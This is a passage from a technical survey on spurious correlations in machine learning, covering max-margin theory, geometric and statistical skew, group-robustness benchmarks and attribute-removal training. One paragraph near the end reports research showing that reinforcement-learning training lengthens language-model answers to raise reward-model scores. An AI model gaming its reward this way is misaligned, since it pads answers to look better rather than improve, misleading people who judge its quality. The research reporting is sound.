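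Averaging the 100 core numbers gives one number with mean ±1 and variance 1. This is the noisy core feature of the earlier Gaussian example, and it allows 84.1% accuracy in every group. The average of the spurious numbers predicts the attribute almost perfectly. The lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%, came from a small model, and for large models the error levelled off at about 55%. In the Gaussian example, the best predictor for the unweighted data has a minority error of 53.9% at λ = 0.9, so the large models did about as badly as if the data had not been reweighted.

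Large models had the lowest worst-group error when λ was 0.5, and also when the spurious numbers carried no information about the attribute. At λ = 0.9, increasing model size raised worst-group error only when the variance ratio was about 1 or more.

### The cost of memorising an example

For their proof, Sagawa and colleagues reduced the core and spurious parts to one number each and added N noise numbers unrelated to the label or attribute. Each noise number has variance σ²_noise/N, so the squared length of an example's noise vector is about σ²_noise for any large N. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a linear model can add a multiple of one example's noise vector to its weights and change its output on that example while barely affecting its output on the others.

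If a linear model can fit every training example, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually approaches the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Raising one example's margin by m through memorisation adds m²/σ²_noise to the squared length of the weights. The squared length of a solution's weights therefore depends on how far each margin would fall short of 1 without memorisation.

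Suppose a model uses only a noiseless attribute, with weight u. Its margins fall short by 1 − u on the majority and 1 + u on the minority. The average squared shortfall is

λ(1 − u)² + (1 − λ)(1 + u)²

which is lowest at u = 2λ − 1, where it equals 4λ(1 − λ). This is the slowdown factor again. A model that uses only the noisy core feature has an average squared shortfall of at least 0.46 at any agreement rate. The attribute is thus the cheaper choice above λ ≈ 0.87. At λ = 0.9, for instance, it costs 0.36. Using both features lowers the cost to about 0.22, but the resulting model still misclassifies more than half of new minority examples. (These figures assume so many training examples that the length of the core and attribute weights themselves hardly matters.)

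Sagawa and colleagues' theorem has five conditions:

- λ is at least 1 − 1/2001;
- the core feature's variance is at least 1;
- the spurious feature's variance is at most 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples;
- σ²_noise is at most n_maj/600²;
- there are at least 100 minority examples.

With enough noise dimensions, the max-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, with high probability. If there are no noise dimensions, the core variance is 1, the attribute is noiseless and λ = 1 − 1/2001, the reweighted model's worst-group error is below 1/4 in the limit of infinite data.

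These conditions require 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, and so at least 200,000 in total. In the simulations, harm was clear at a ratio of only nine to one. The theorem therefore proves that large models can fail in this way, but it gives little indication of how much imbalance is needed.

### Why reweighting loses its effect

The max-margin classifier is the same with or without reweighting. When an example's margin m is large, its logistic loss is close to e^(−m), and giving the example a weight v changes this to

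v e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln v))

Weighting an example by v has the same effect as lowering its margin by ln v. Balancing the groups in Waterbirds gives each waterbird on land 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, which is equivalent to lowering the waterbird's margin by 4.1. That is a large change when margins are around 2. But a model that fits every example can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its parameters, so the margins grow without limit and a difference of 4.1 becomes negligible.

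Reweighting can still help if the model is too small to fit all the training data, or if something such as early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights keeps the margins small. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularisation lowered the worst-group error of large models but raised their average error. Discarding majority examples does change the max-margin classifier, because a model that uses the core feature then has fewer examples to memorise.

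### Geometric skew

The core feature in Sagawa and colleagues' model is noisy, so the attribute adds information about the label in training. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur asked why classifiers also use the attribute when the core feature would be enough, in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020). They studied linear classifiers on "easy-to-learn" tasks, where the core features determine the label and have the same distribution in training and test. The attribute takes two values in training, is independent of the core features given the label, and is a separate entry in the input.

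The two-by-two model is the simplest such task. With weights w_c on the core feature and w_a on the attribute, the margin is w_c + w_a on the majority and w_c − w_a on the minority. The weights with the smallest norm that make both margins at least 1 are w_c = 1 and w_a = 0, so the max-margin classifier ignores the attribute for any λ below 1.

Images are different because birds of one class don't all look alike. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs longer weights to separate more images, probably because larger samples include more unusual ones. Let w_all be the shortest weights on the core features alone that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and let w_min be the shortest that do so for the minority. Because the minority is small, w_min is much shorter. A classifier can then save length by using the attribute for the majority and something like w_min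 for the rest. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in length geometric skew. For attribute values of ±1, they prove that

1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ w_a ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1

If w_min is 1/25 as long as w_all, the attribute's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the attribute then lowers a majority example's margin by at least 1.2, which misclassifies an example whose margin was 1. If w_min is 90% as long as w_all, the attribute's weight is at most 0.11.

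The same geometry can cause failures that measuring mutual information would not detect. In one experiment, most of the cat and dog training photographs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, and tint was unrelated to species. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20% when all the test images had the green tint. Nagarajan and colleagues traced the failure to a pattern in the difference between two colour channels. This pattern was correlated with the label, although the tint was not.

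### Statistical skew

Gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier very slowly, and real training stops long before it gets there. Statistical skew is the reliance on the attribute that remains for this reason. In the two-by-two model with the loss e^(−m), the attribute's weight settles at the same limit as with cross-entropy, while the core feature's weight keeps growing with the logarithm of the training time t. After long training, their ratio is about

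w_a/w_c ≈ ½ ln(λ/(1−λ)) / ln(2t√(λ(1−λ)))

At λ = 0.9, the ratio falls to 0.2 after about 400 units of time, to 0.1 after 98,000, and to 0.05 after 5.8 billion. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio shrinks at this logarithmic rate in every easy-to-learn task without geometric skew, and that it shrinks more slowly when λ is higher.

To test for statistical skew in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of each image, one whose attribute agreed with the label and one whose attribute disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new points to separate, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the duplicated data still became more sensitive to changes in the attribute's strength and its correlation with the label.

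In the two-by-two model, such a small ratio causes errors only if the attribute is stronger, or the core feature weaker, at test time than in training.

### The margin argument

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that a max-margin classifier can rely more on the attribute than on a core feature that predicts the label perfectly. Each input in their setup consists of the attribute multiplied by a constant B, the label itself as the core feature, and d − 2 random numbers with variance 1. Because B is large, even a small weight on the attribute changes the output a lot.

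A simplified calculation shows why the attribute can win. Let the core feature contribute c to the margin and the attribute 1 − c. Majority examples then have a margin of 1. The k counterexamples have a margin of only 2c − 1, so the classifier has to gain another 2(1 − c) on each of them by memorising its noise. The noise vectors have a squared length of about d. If B is large and the vectors are nearly perpendicular, the squared length of all the weights together is about

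c² + 4(k/d)(1 − c)²

This is smallest at c = 4k/(4k + d), so the attribute outweighs the core feature when there are fewer than about d/4 counterexamples.

The theorem applies to large training sets in which counterexamples are less than a tenth of the data. It requires d to be at least C₁k log(3n) and B to be above C₂√(d/k), but the paper does not specify the constants C₁ and C₂. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the attribute contributes more than the core feature, and accuracy on new minority examples is no better than chance.

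To memorise every counterexample, a model needs many more parameters than there are counterexamples, but it can have fewer parameters than there are training examples. By the simplified calculation, 1,000 noise dimensions would be enough for a dataset with 240 counterexamples among 4,795 examples.

In Puli and colleagues' demonstration, a linear model with 300 inputs classified all 1,000 training examples correctly at λ = 0.9. Its test accuracy was about 90% on the majority and 30% on the minority. The training set had roughly 100 counterexamples, more than the simplified threshold of d/4 = 75, so the true max-margin classifier would probably have relied more on the core feature. Slow convergence, as in statistical skew, may explain part of the result.

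A classifier that uses only the core feature has the same margin on every example, whereas one that uses the attribute tends to have larger margins on the majority. Puli and colleagues prove that if d is smaller than n, any linear classifier in their model that has equal margins on all training examples uses only the core feature. They therefore tested losses that penalise margins above a certain size. Adding a penalty on the squared output raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA. The improvement supports the margin argument but doesn't establish it as the explanation, because *Gradient Starvation* had already proposed the same penalty for a different reason.

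### Regularisation and correlated features

The max-margin results all depend on a preference for short weights. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show how this preference works in linear regression, where the label is a number that depends on the core features plus noise. They measure reliance on the spurious features by replacing an example's core features with those of an unrelated example, then calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original label.

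With enough data for a unique least-squares solution, unregularised regression does not rely on spurious features on average, however strongly they correlate with the core features. Its weights are the true ones plus an error caused by label noise, and that error does not favour the spurious features. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared weights, creates reliance. For example, take one core and one spurious feature with a correlation of 0.8 and true weights of 1 and 0. With unlimited data, a penalty of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.81 and 0.14, and a penalty of 1 changes them to 0.40 and 0.24. This happens because two moderate weights on correlated features have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight that gives similar predictions.

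Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest loss on data like the training set lies in a range where reliance on spurious features is positive and still increases with the penalty. Someone who tunes the penalty on such data will therefore choose a model that relies on them somewhat. They also prove that a regression on many random features behaves like a linear regression with added regularisation, whose strength depends on the number of random features. A large model can therefore rely on spurious features even without an explicit penalty.

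In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, regularisation helped the worst group because it stopped large models trained with a reweighted loss from memorising the minority examples. Which effect is stronger will depend on how much memorisation the penalty prevents and how much it shrinks the core weights.

### A lower bound for any method

A different training method might avoid these failures, but the number of minority examples can limit every method. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2022) studies the minimax excess risk, which is how far the best possible algorithm's error exceeds the unavoidable minimum on the hardest problem in a given class. In its setting, the test data come equally from both groups, and the algorithm knows each training example's group.

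In their main setting for groups, the input is a single number between 0 and 1. The probability of the label given the input is the same in both groups and changes slowly with the input. The groups differ only in which inputs are common. Their overlap τ is one minus the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to any set of inputs. It is 0 if the groups share no inputs and 1 if their distributions are identical. The bound is

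excess risk ≥ 1 / (200 [n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ]^(1/3))

The expression in square brackets acts as an effective sample size. The table gives its value for the 240 minority and 4,555 majority examples of Waterbirds.

| Overlap τ | Effective sample size | Lower bound relative to full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 2.15 |
| 0.1 | 912 | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 2,638 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 4,795 | 1 |

Without overlap, majority examples don't help, and halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples. The bound is only 0.06 percentage points for an effective sample size of 480, so it is mainly useful for showing how error scales with the data. For imbalanced classes, Chatterji and colleagues also prove a bound of 1/(600 n_min^(1/3)), which additional majority examples never reduce.

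The overlap depends on what the algorithm is given as input. Whole photographs of birds on land and on water have almost no overlap. But landbirds make up 76.8% of the majority and 76.7% of the minority in Waterbirds, so if the input contained only the bird, the overlap would be close to 1 and nearly every majority image would be useful. Chatterji and colleagues say that a method needs additional structure to get past the limit, and knowing which features are core is that kind of structure.

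They checked the scaling on photographs of cats and dogs, starting with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs. Adding only dogs raised the accuracy of convolutional networks by about 6%, while adding only cats had little effect or lowered it. Adding both in the original ratio was less than 2% better than adding dogs alone. The experiment tested class imbalance, so it supports the bound for classes more directly than the bound for groups.

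### Training on a weaker model's labels

A shortage of minority examples can also affect a model indirectly, through another model that labels its training data. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong pretrained student model learns from a weaker teacher model's labels and often becomes more accurate than the teacher. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse this for a regression task where the minority share is η_ℓ in the teacher's labelled data and η_u in the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student.

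When there are plenty of unlabelled examples and the two models represent the group in unrelated ways, the student's improvement over its teacher is proportional to

(p − 1) + s[(η_t − η_ℓ)² − (η_u − η_ℓ)²]

where η_t is the minority share at test, p is one more than the number of dimensions in which the teacher represents the group, and s measures how far apart the groups are in that representation. The improvement decreases with the squared gap between the two training shares.

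For a teacher trained with a 5% minority and a test set split evenly, the part in square brackets is 0.20 if the unlabelled data also have a 5% minority, and zero if they are balanced. Balancing only the unlabelled data therefore removes part of the student's advantage, probably because it gives the student more examples that the teacher labels badly. With minority shares of 40% for the teacher and 10% for the student, the student does worse than its teacher when s is more than 12.5(p − 1).

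Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on four image datasets, using pairs of pretrained networks and training only the final layer. When the teacher's data were balanced, the student improved more if the unlabelled data had a larger minority share. When the teacher's data had the original skew, the student improved most with similarly skewed unlabelled data and improved less as the unlabelled data became more balanced. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss less sensitive to wrong labels, raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

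### Which examples create the reliance

Some examples in a group contribute far more than others to reliance on the attribute, a difference that group sizes don't capture. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) showed this in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* using CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They trained a network on the unmodified images and used each image's error early in training to estimate how hard its core features were to learn. They then drew a line through 100 images of one class and trained a new network. At test, they drew the same line through every image of another class.

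The network misclassified almost none of the test images as the class with the line when the 100 images were the easiest in their class, and nearly all of them when the 100 were the hardest. The mutual information between label and line is about 0.007 bits in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

The training curves suggest how this happens. When the line was in easy images, the network picked it up in the first few epochs and later stopped using it. Once the core features alone give an image a low loss, the line can barely reduce it further, whereas in a hard image the line continues to reduce the loss. The amount of memorisation required leads to the same prediction, because a model that used only core features would have to memorise the hard images.

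Mulchandani and Kim found the same effect in CelebA, with sex as the label and eyeglasses as the attribute. In the training set, 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but removing up to 97% of these men, starting with the easiest, did not help.

The harmful examples are harder to find when the attribute is strongly tied to the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves, for its linearised network, that if the spurious feature is learned faster, the expected loss early in training is below log 2 on every majority example and above log 2 on every minority example. A difficulty score based on this loss therefore mostly reflects which group an example belongs to, and removing the "hardest" examples would remove the counterexamples.

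The paper therefore calculates two scores. A first network learns mainly the attribute, and its average loss on an example measures how hard the spurious part is. A second network learns what the first has missed, and its loss measures how hard the core part is. The method keeps examples without a strong spurious feature and fills the remaining places according to core difficulty. The table shows worst-group accuracy after ordinary training on different selections of examples, with the classes weighted equally. Coloured MNIST has an agreement rate of 0.995 here, and MetaShift is a collection of photographs in different contexts.

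| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% |
| Easiest 10% by early error | 39.9% | 0% | 53.5% |
| Hardest 10% by early error | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% |
| 10% selected with the two scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% |
| Random 10% with balanced groups | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% |

On Waterbirds, a random selection with balanced groups works as well as the two scores, so balance alone could explain the improvement. The two scores do better than balanced groups on MetaShift, which is better evidence that core difficulty matters. They also do better on Coloured MNIST, but the result for balanced groups there has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across runs.

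## How well the measured dependence predicts failure on shifted groups

Within a single dataset, the mutual information between label and attribute mostly predicts how badly an ordinarily trained (ERM) model does on its worst group. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, compared two versions of Waterbirds. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.4% when the share of birds with the matching background rose from 95% to 100%. If the class proportions stay the same, this change raises the mutual information from 0.54 bits to 0.78 bits, which is the full entropy of the label.

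The 100% version has no landbirds on water and no waterbirds on land, so these groups appear only at test time. As in the two-by-two model at λ = 1, nothing in the training set shows that the label refers to the bird rather than the background. Liu and colleagues point out that the same images and labels would also fit a task of classifying backgrounds.

A network that copied the background perfectly would score zero on the missing groups. This one scored 46.4%, so it must have used the birds to some extent or misread some of the backgrounds. The training data had no counterexamples, so the balance between bird and background must depend on which features the network can extract easily, including those it learned in pretraining.

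### The same comparison across datasets

Yang and colleagues benchmarked 20 training methods, with ERM as the baseline, on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They used the same procedure throughout, so the datasets can be compared. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best on validation data, and repeated the training with three random seeds. They trained over 10,000 models. The ERM results below come from the setting where the attributes are unknown during both training and validation, so the researchers selected models by accuracy on the worst class.

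ERM's worst-group accuracy was 69.1% on Waterbirds and 57.6% on CelebA, although the normalised mutual information is about six times as high in Waterbirds (0.67 against 0.11). Sagawa and colleagues had earlier also found lower accuracy on CelebA (41.1%) than on Waterbirds (60.0%).

In the benchmark's version of MetaShift, the model has to tell cats from dogs, and cats are indoors more often than dogs are. The sizes of the largest and smallest groups put the normalised mutual information between 0.03 and 0.13, so the dependence is about as weak as in CelebA or weaker. Yet ERM reached 82.1% accuracy on the worst group, 24.5 points more than on CelebA.

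The smallest group's share of the training data predicts failure on shifted groups much better than mutual information does. The table leaves out two datasets without attribute labels and one with an empty group.

| Dataset | Smallest group (training images or texts) | Share of training data | ERM worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite (X-rays from two hospitals) | 574 | 0.2% | 50.1% |
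| CheXpert (X-rays) | 506 | 0.3% | 41.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 1,003 | 0.7% | 63.2% |
| MultiNLI (contradiction between sentences) | 1,521 | 0.7% | 66.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 0.9% | 57.6% |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1.2% | 69.1% |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-rays) | 7,846 | 2.6% | 68.6% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 676 | 4.2% | 80.4% |
| MetaShift | 196 | 8.6% | 82.1% |

The rank correlation between accuracy and the smallest group's share of the data is 0.92, where 1 would mean that both put the datasets in the same order. The rank correlation between accuracy and the number of examples in that group is −0.17. CelebA has 25 times as many blond men as Waterbirds has waterbirds on land, but blond men make up a smaller share of their dataset, and a group's share determines its weight in the average loss.

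Nine datasets are too few to establish a general rule. The share also depends on how finely the designers divided the data. CheXpert has twelve groups, based on race, sex and diagnosis, while CelebA has four. Several of these datasets have little or no spurious correlation by Yang and colleagues' classification. They are difficult because some classes or attribute values are rare, which is another reason mutual information alone can't predict worst-group accuracy.

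### Why CelebA does worse than its mutual information suggests

The log-odds rule for the best predictor explains much of the reversal. On land backgrounds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1 in the Waterbirds training set. Among men in CelebA, non-blond people outnumber blond people by 48 to 1. A model that has learned these frequencies needs almost equally strong evidence from the core features before it will predict "waterbird" or "blond". The frequency of the class and the attribute each supply part of the odds:

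| Contribution to the log-odds of the correct class | Waterbird on land | Blond man |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the class | −1.20 | −1.74 |
| Attribute | −2.94 | −2.13 |
| Total | −4.13 | −3.88 |

Mutual information is much lower in CelebA than in Waterbirds because it averages over the whole dataset, and most people in CelebA are women, whose sex only weakly predicts their hair colour. Men in CelebA are nearly as unlikely to be blond as birds on land are to be waterbirds, but blond men make up under 1% of the data and barely affect the average.

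By this calculation alone, CelebA should be slightly easier than Waterbirds. A harder core feature could explain why its worst-group accuracy is lower. If we adjust the clarity of the Gaussian core feature from the earlier examples until the best predictor matches the benchmark's accuracy on the two groups, the core feature alone must be 95.6% accurate in Waterbirds and 93.2% in CelebA. This 2.4-point difference in the core feature's accuracy is enough to produce an 11.5-point difference on the worst group. Hair colour might well be the less clear feature, since the boundary between dark blond and light brown is a matter of judgement, but the benchmark did not test this.

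It did, in effect, test class imbalance. Balancing the classes removes the first row of the table and leaves a smaller obstacle for blond men (−2.13) than for waterbirds on land (−2.94). When Yang and colleagues drew the classes equally often during training, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.6% to 74.1% on CelebA but only from 69.1% to 70.0% on Waterbirds. CelebA therefore went from having the lower worst-group accuracy to having the higher, as the calculation predicts.

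Other ways of balancing classes give weaker support. Weighting the loss by class raised CelebA to 69.6%, still below Waterbirds at 71.9%. The Gaussian model also predicts that balancing will raise Waterbirds to about 80%, far more than either method achieved. Class imbalance probably explains a large part of CelebA's low score, but the simple model leaves out something that affects Waterbirds.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that drawing the smaller class more often, or giving it more weight in the loss, can lower worst-group accuracy over successive epochs until it is no better than without balancing. Removing examples from the larger class sometimes worked better, depending on how the groups were structured. A single accuracy figure for a class-balanced model is therefore an imperfect measure of how much harm class imbalance does.

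### Different results from the same data

Mutual information is a property of the dataset, so it can't account for the large differences between models trained on the same data. For ERM on standard Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 64.9%, Kumar 57.3%, Sagawa and colleagues 60.0%, Yang and colleagues 69.1%, and Halder and colleagues 29.75%. This range of 39 points is about twice the drop that Liu and colleagues found when agreement rose from 95% to 100%, so the effect of dependence is visible only when the training procedure stays the same.

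Worst-group accuracy depends partly on when training stops. Yang and colleagues compared several stopping rules with an ideal rule that stops when worst-group accuracy is highest. On CelebA, stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy left worst-group accuracy 18.6 points below the ideal on average, while stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy left it 5.0 points below. On CheXpert the gaps were 30.9 and 0.4 points. On MetaShift, where the groups are less unequal, the choice made little difference, with gaps of 1.9 and 1.5 points.

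The choice of failure measure also matters, because worst-group accuracy doesn't measure precision, which is how often predictions of a given class are right. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. For example, the CelebA test set has 180 blond men and 7,535 non-blond men. Suppose one model recognises 60% of the blond men and mislabels 1% of the others as blond. It is right 59% of the time when it calls a man blond. A model that recognises 90% of the blond men but mislabels 5% of the others does much better on the worst group, but its precision is only 30%. In a medical test, that drop in precision could matter more than the gain in worst-group accuracy.

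### Does unique information predict better?

In 2024, Halder and colleagues proposed measuring spuriousness by the unique information in the spurious feature. They tested this measure on Waterbirds and on two versions of a synthetic dataset called Dominoes, which differ in their degree of bias. Each Dominoes image has a handwritten zero or one above a car or truck. The vehicle is the label and the digit is the spurious attribute.

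The researchers made three versions of each training set: one with balanced groups, one with two backgrounds added together, and one with half of one background joined to half of the other. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each version. They tested the networks trained on mixed backgrounds on unmodified images.

| Training data | Waterbirds: unique information (bits) | Waterbirds: worst group | Dominoes 1.0: unique information (bits) | Dominoes 1.0: worst group | Dominoes 2.0: unique information (bits) | Dominoes 2.0: worst group |
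|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.167 | 29.8% | 0.173 | 90.7% | 0.562 | 79.8% |
| Balanced groups | 0.0001 | 86.6% | 0.0002 | 91.4% | 0.246 | 86.9% |
| Backgrounds added | 0.0001 | 89.9% | 0.00004 | 94.7% | 0.00001 | 85.5% |
| Backgrounds joined | 0.00007 | 93.0% | 0.000006 | 96.5% | 0.000003 | 87.4% |

Within each dataset, the version with the most unique information has the lowest worst-group accuracy. Among the other versions, accuracy also falls as unique information rises, except in Dominoes 2.0, where the balanced version has far more unique information than the version with added backgrounds but slightly higher accuracy.

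The measure does not predict differences in worst-group accuracy between datasets. The original versions of Waterbirds and Dominoes 1.0 have almost the same unique information, but their worst-group accuracies are 61 points apart. Dominoes 2.0 has more than three times as much unique information as Waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy is 50 points higher. Vehicles are probably much easier to tell apart than types of bird, so a network can learn them even when the digit is a strong shortcut.

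The comparisons within datasets don't show that unique information is better than ordinary mutual information. Balancing the groups makes the background independent of the label, and mixing the backgrounds makes the background nearly useless for predicting the label, so any sensible measure of dependence would decrease in both cases.

The estimates are doubtful. Unique and redundant information together should equal the mutual information between background and label, but for the original Waterbirds they total 0.17 bits, about a third of the 0.54 bits in the group counts. For the birds, the sum is less than 0.006 bits, although the type of bird completely determines the label. The clusters of compressed images evidently lost almost everything that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. The balanced version of Dominoes 2.0 still has 0.246 bits of unique information, although a digit independent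 of the label should have none. Halder and colleagues warn that a small change in the data can greatly affect the estimates.

Halder and colleagues (2025) report that their new measure agrees with worst-group accuracy on six benchmark datasets under various experimental settings. If the two agree as a single dataset is modified, the measure would be useful for checking whether a repair has worked. Choosing between two unrelated datasets requires agreement across datasets, which is harder to achieve because the difficulty of the core feature also varies.

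### Informative features that are not core

A measure that needs features already divided into core and spurious can't help find that division. The rankings in *FiLoRA* showed that mutual information doesn't separate core from spurious features either. *FiLoRA* uses Tiny MM-IMDb, a set of film posters and plot summaries labeled by genre, and CREMA-D and RAVDESS, in which actors express emotions. The researchers tagged features as core or spurious and sorted them into groups such as facial motion or visual surface.

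In CREMA-D, visual surface features and visual effects were more informative about the emotion than tiny facial movements, which are closer to what the label means. In RAVDESS, surface features and facial expressions were about equally informative. The same kind of feature can also be core in one task and spurious in another. The meaning of the text is mostly core for film genres, because the plot summary describes the film. In the emotion recordings, what an actor says is a poor guide to the emotion, so many of the tags describing it are spurious.

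The paper's finding that spurious features separate the labels almost as well as core features is based on counts of which tagged feature groups appeared in the instructions written for each example. These counts measure what information the features contain, not what a trained network uses. When separation was measured by ordinary geometric distance, core features had a modest advantage in every dataset.

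To study what a network uses, the researchers added a small trainable module for each type of evidence to frozen multimodal models, with a gate controlling each module's strength. They measured reliance by how much the log-probability of the correct label changes when a gate changes slightly. With neutral instructions, the models were 1.27 times as sensitive to the core gates as to the spurious gates in CREMA-D, 1.08 times in RAVDESS and 0.69 times in Tiny MM-IMDb.

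The models relied most on spurious evidence for film posters, the dataset where that evidence was most useful. When the researchers had another model guess the labels from incidental cues alone, it was right 68% of the time for films, 61% for CREMA-D and 59% for RAVDESS. However, usefulness did not fully predict reliance, which was higher for RAVDESS than for CREMA-D.

With the dataset unchanged, instructions altered how much the modules relied on core features relative to spurious ones. Averaged over the evaluation, the ratio of core to spurious sensitivity was 2.59 when the instruction was to focus on core evidence, 1.14 when it was neutral and 0.45 when it was to ignore core evidence. The same inputs and true labels are therefore compatible with very different patterns of reliance. However, the researchers had trained the modules to respond this way, partly by using the guesses from incidental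 cues as training labels, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary model would follow such instructions.

### Predictiveness and ease of extraction

Two features with equal mutual information with the label can differ in how easily a network extracts them. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated data from two hidden features and varied how reliably each one predicts the label (its predictivity) independently of how easily a model can extract it (its availability). A model has a shortcut bias if it relies too much on the feature that is easier to extract but less predictive.

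The simplest way to make a feature easier to extract is to make its signal larger. Suppose a linear model receives a core feature at its normal size and an attribute multiplied by three, and all weights start at zero. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the feature's size times its correlation with the label. The feature's effect on the output is its size times its weight, so that effect initially grows in proportion to

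size² × correlation

If the core feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, its correlation is 0.9 and its effect grows at a rate of 0.9. An attribute that agrees only 75% of the time has a correlation of 0.5, but its effect grows at a rate of 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, five times as fast. Its mutual information with the label is 0.19 bits, compared with 0.71 bits for the core feature.

In a linear model this advantage is temporary. The loss has a single minimum when the features are noisy, and multiplying a feature by three only divides its best weight by three. Accordingly, Hermann and colleagues found little shortcut bias in linear models, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units created it. They also found that some changes to more realistic images made a shortcut easier to extract and increased the bias of standard networks.

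Experiments that hold the dependence fixed support the same conclusion. In two of them, Qiu and colleagues used attributes of different complexity, and Mulchandani and Kim drew lines through easy or hard images. How easily a model can extract the spurious attribute and how hard the core feature is to learn are therefore both tested causes of failure in controlled data, but nobody has isolated how much of the difference between Waterbirds and CelebA they explain.

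How early a network learns the attribute also affects whether the problem is detectable from the training run. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) introduced two versions of SpuCoSun, one with a spurious feature that networks learn early and one with a feature they learn later. Methods that try to infer the groups from a network's behaviour had trouble with the second version. An attribute can thus be strongly associated with the label and still barely affect the early errors that these methods use.

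### What pretraining changes

Pretraining can make core features easier to extract before the network trains on the biased data. Yang and colleagues compared image models pretrained on ImageNet-1K, on the larger ImageNet-21K, and with SWAG, a method that uses even more images. Worst-group accuracy rose consistently and significantly with each increase in pretraining data. The mutual information in the biased training sets stayed the same, so the improvement must come from what the models learned in pretraining. The comparison can't separate the effect of more images from that of more varied images.

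Models pretrained with labels usually did better on the worst group than models pretrained without them. Architecture had a less consistent effect. Neither convolutional networks nor vision transformers was better on all image datasets, and on text basic BERT was competitive with its variants.

In *FiLoRA*, a larger model still relied on spurious features. On film posters, a 7-billion-parameter model had a sensitivity of 0.11 to core gates and 0.16 to spurious ones, while a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family had 0.17 and 0.21. The ratio of core to spurious sensitivity rose only from 0.69 to 0.81. This is weak evidence about scale in general, because the comparison has just two models and the gates belong to the added modules.

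### Language models

In language models, too, the same level of dependence can hurt performance by very different amounts. When Matton and colleagues reversed equally strong associations in two tasks, their fine-tuned models did much worse at mathematics than at classifying occupations.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) set the degree of spurious correlation in synthetic fine-tuning data at 10% or 90% and compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate given answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses answers individually marked as good or bad. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions about documents.

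Models often did worse when the dependence was higher (90% rather than 10%), but not always, and the size of the effect varied with the task and training method. The two preference-based methods were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning held up better on complex tasks with a lot of context.

Answer length is a well-known spurious attribute in preference data. A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers and then scores new answers during reinforcement learning. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, length has only 0.03 bits of mutual information with their choice. The best predictor then gives the longer answer an advantage of just 0.41 in log-odds, which will rarely outweigh a clear difference in quality.

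Reinforcement learning can make this small advantage much more important, because training favors whatever raises the model's score. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for much of the increase in reward during this training. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning alone. Group shift doesn't describe this situation well, since the trained model can produce answers longer than any in the preference data. The mutual information in that data measures how much length helped predict people's past choices, but doesn't limit how much later training will increase it.

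## Removing attribute information from the learned representation

If a network's internal representation Z contained no information about the attribute A, the final layer couldn't use A, however closely A followed the label in training. Several training methods therefore add a penalty on the mutual information I(Z;A) to the usual loss. The penalty requires someone to name the attribute in advance and to label or measure it in every training example.

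### Training against an attribute predictor

In the method of Kim and colleagues, one part of the network, f, turns an image into the representation Z, and a second part, g, predicts the label from Z. Training minimises

label cross-entropy + β I(Z;A)

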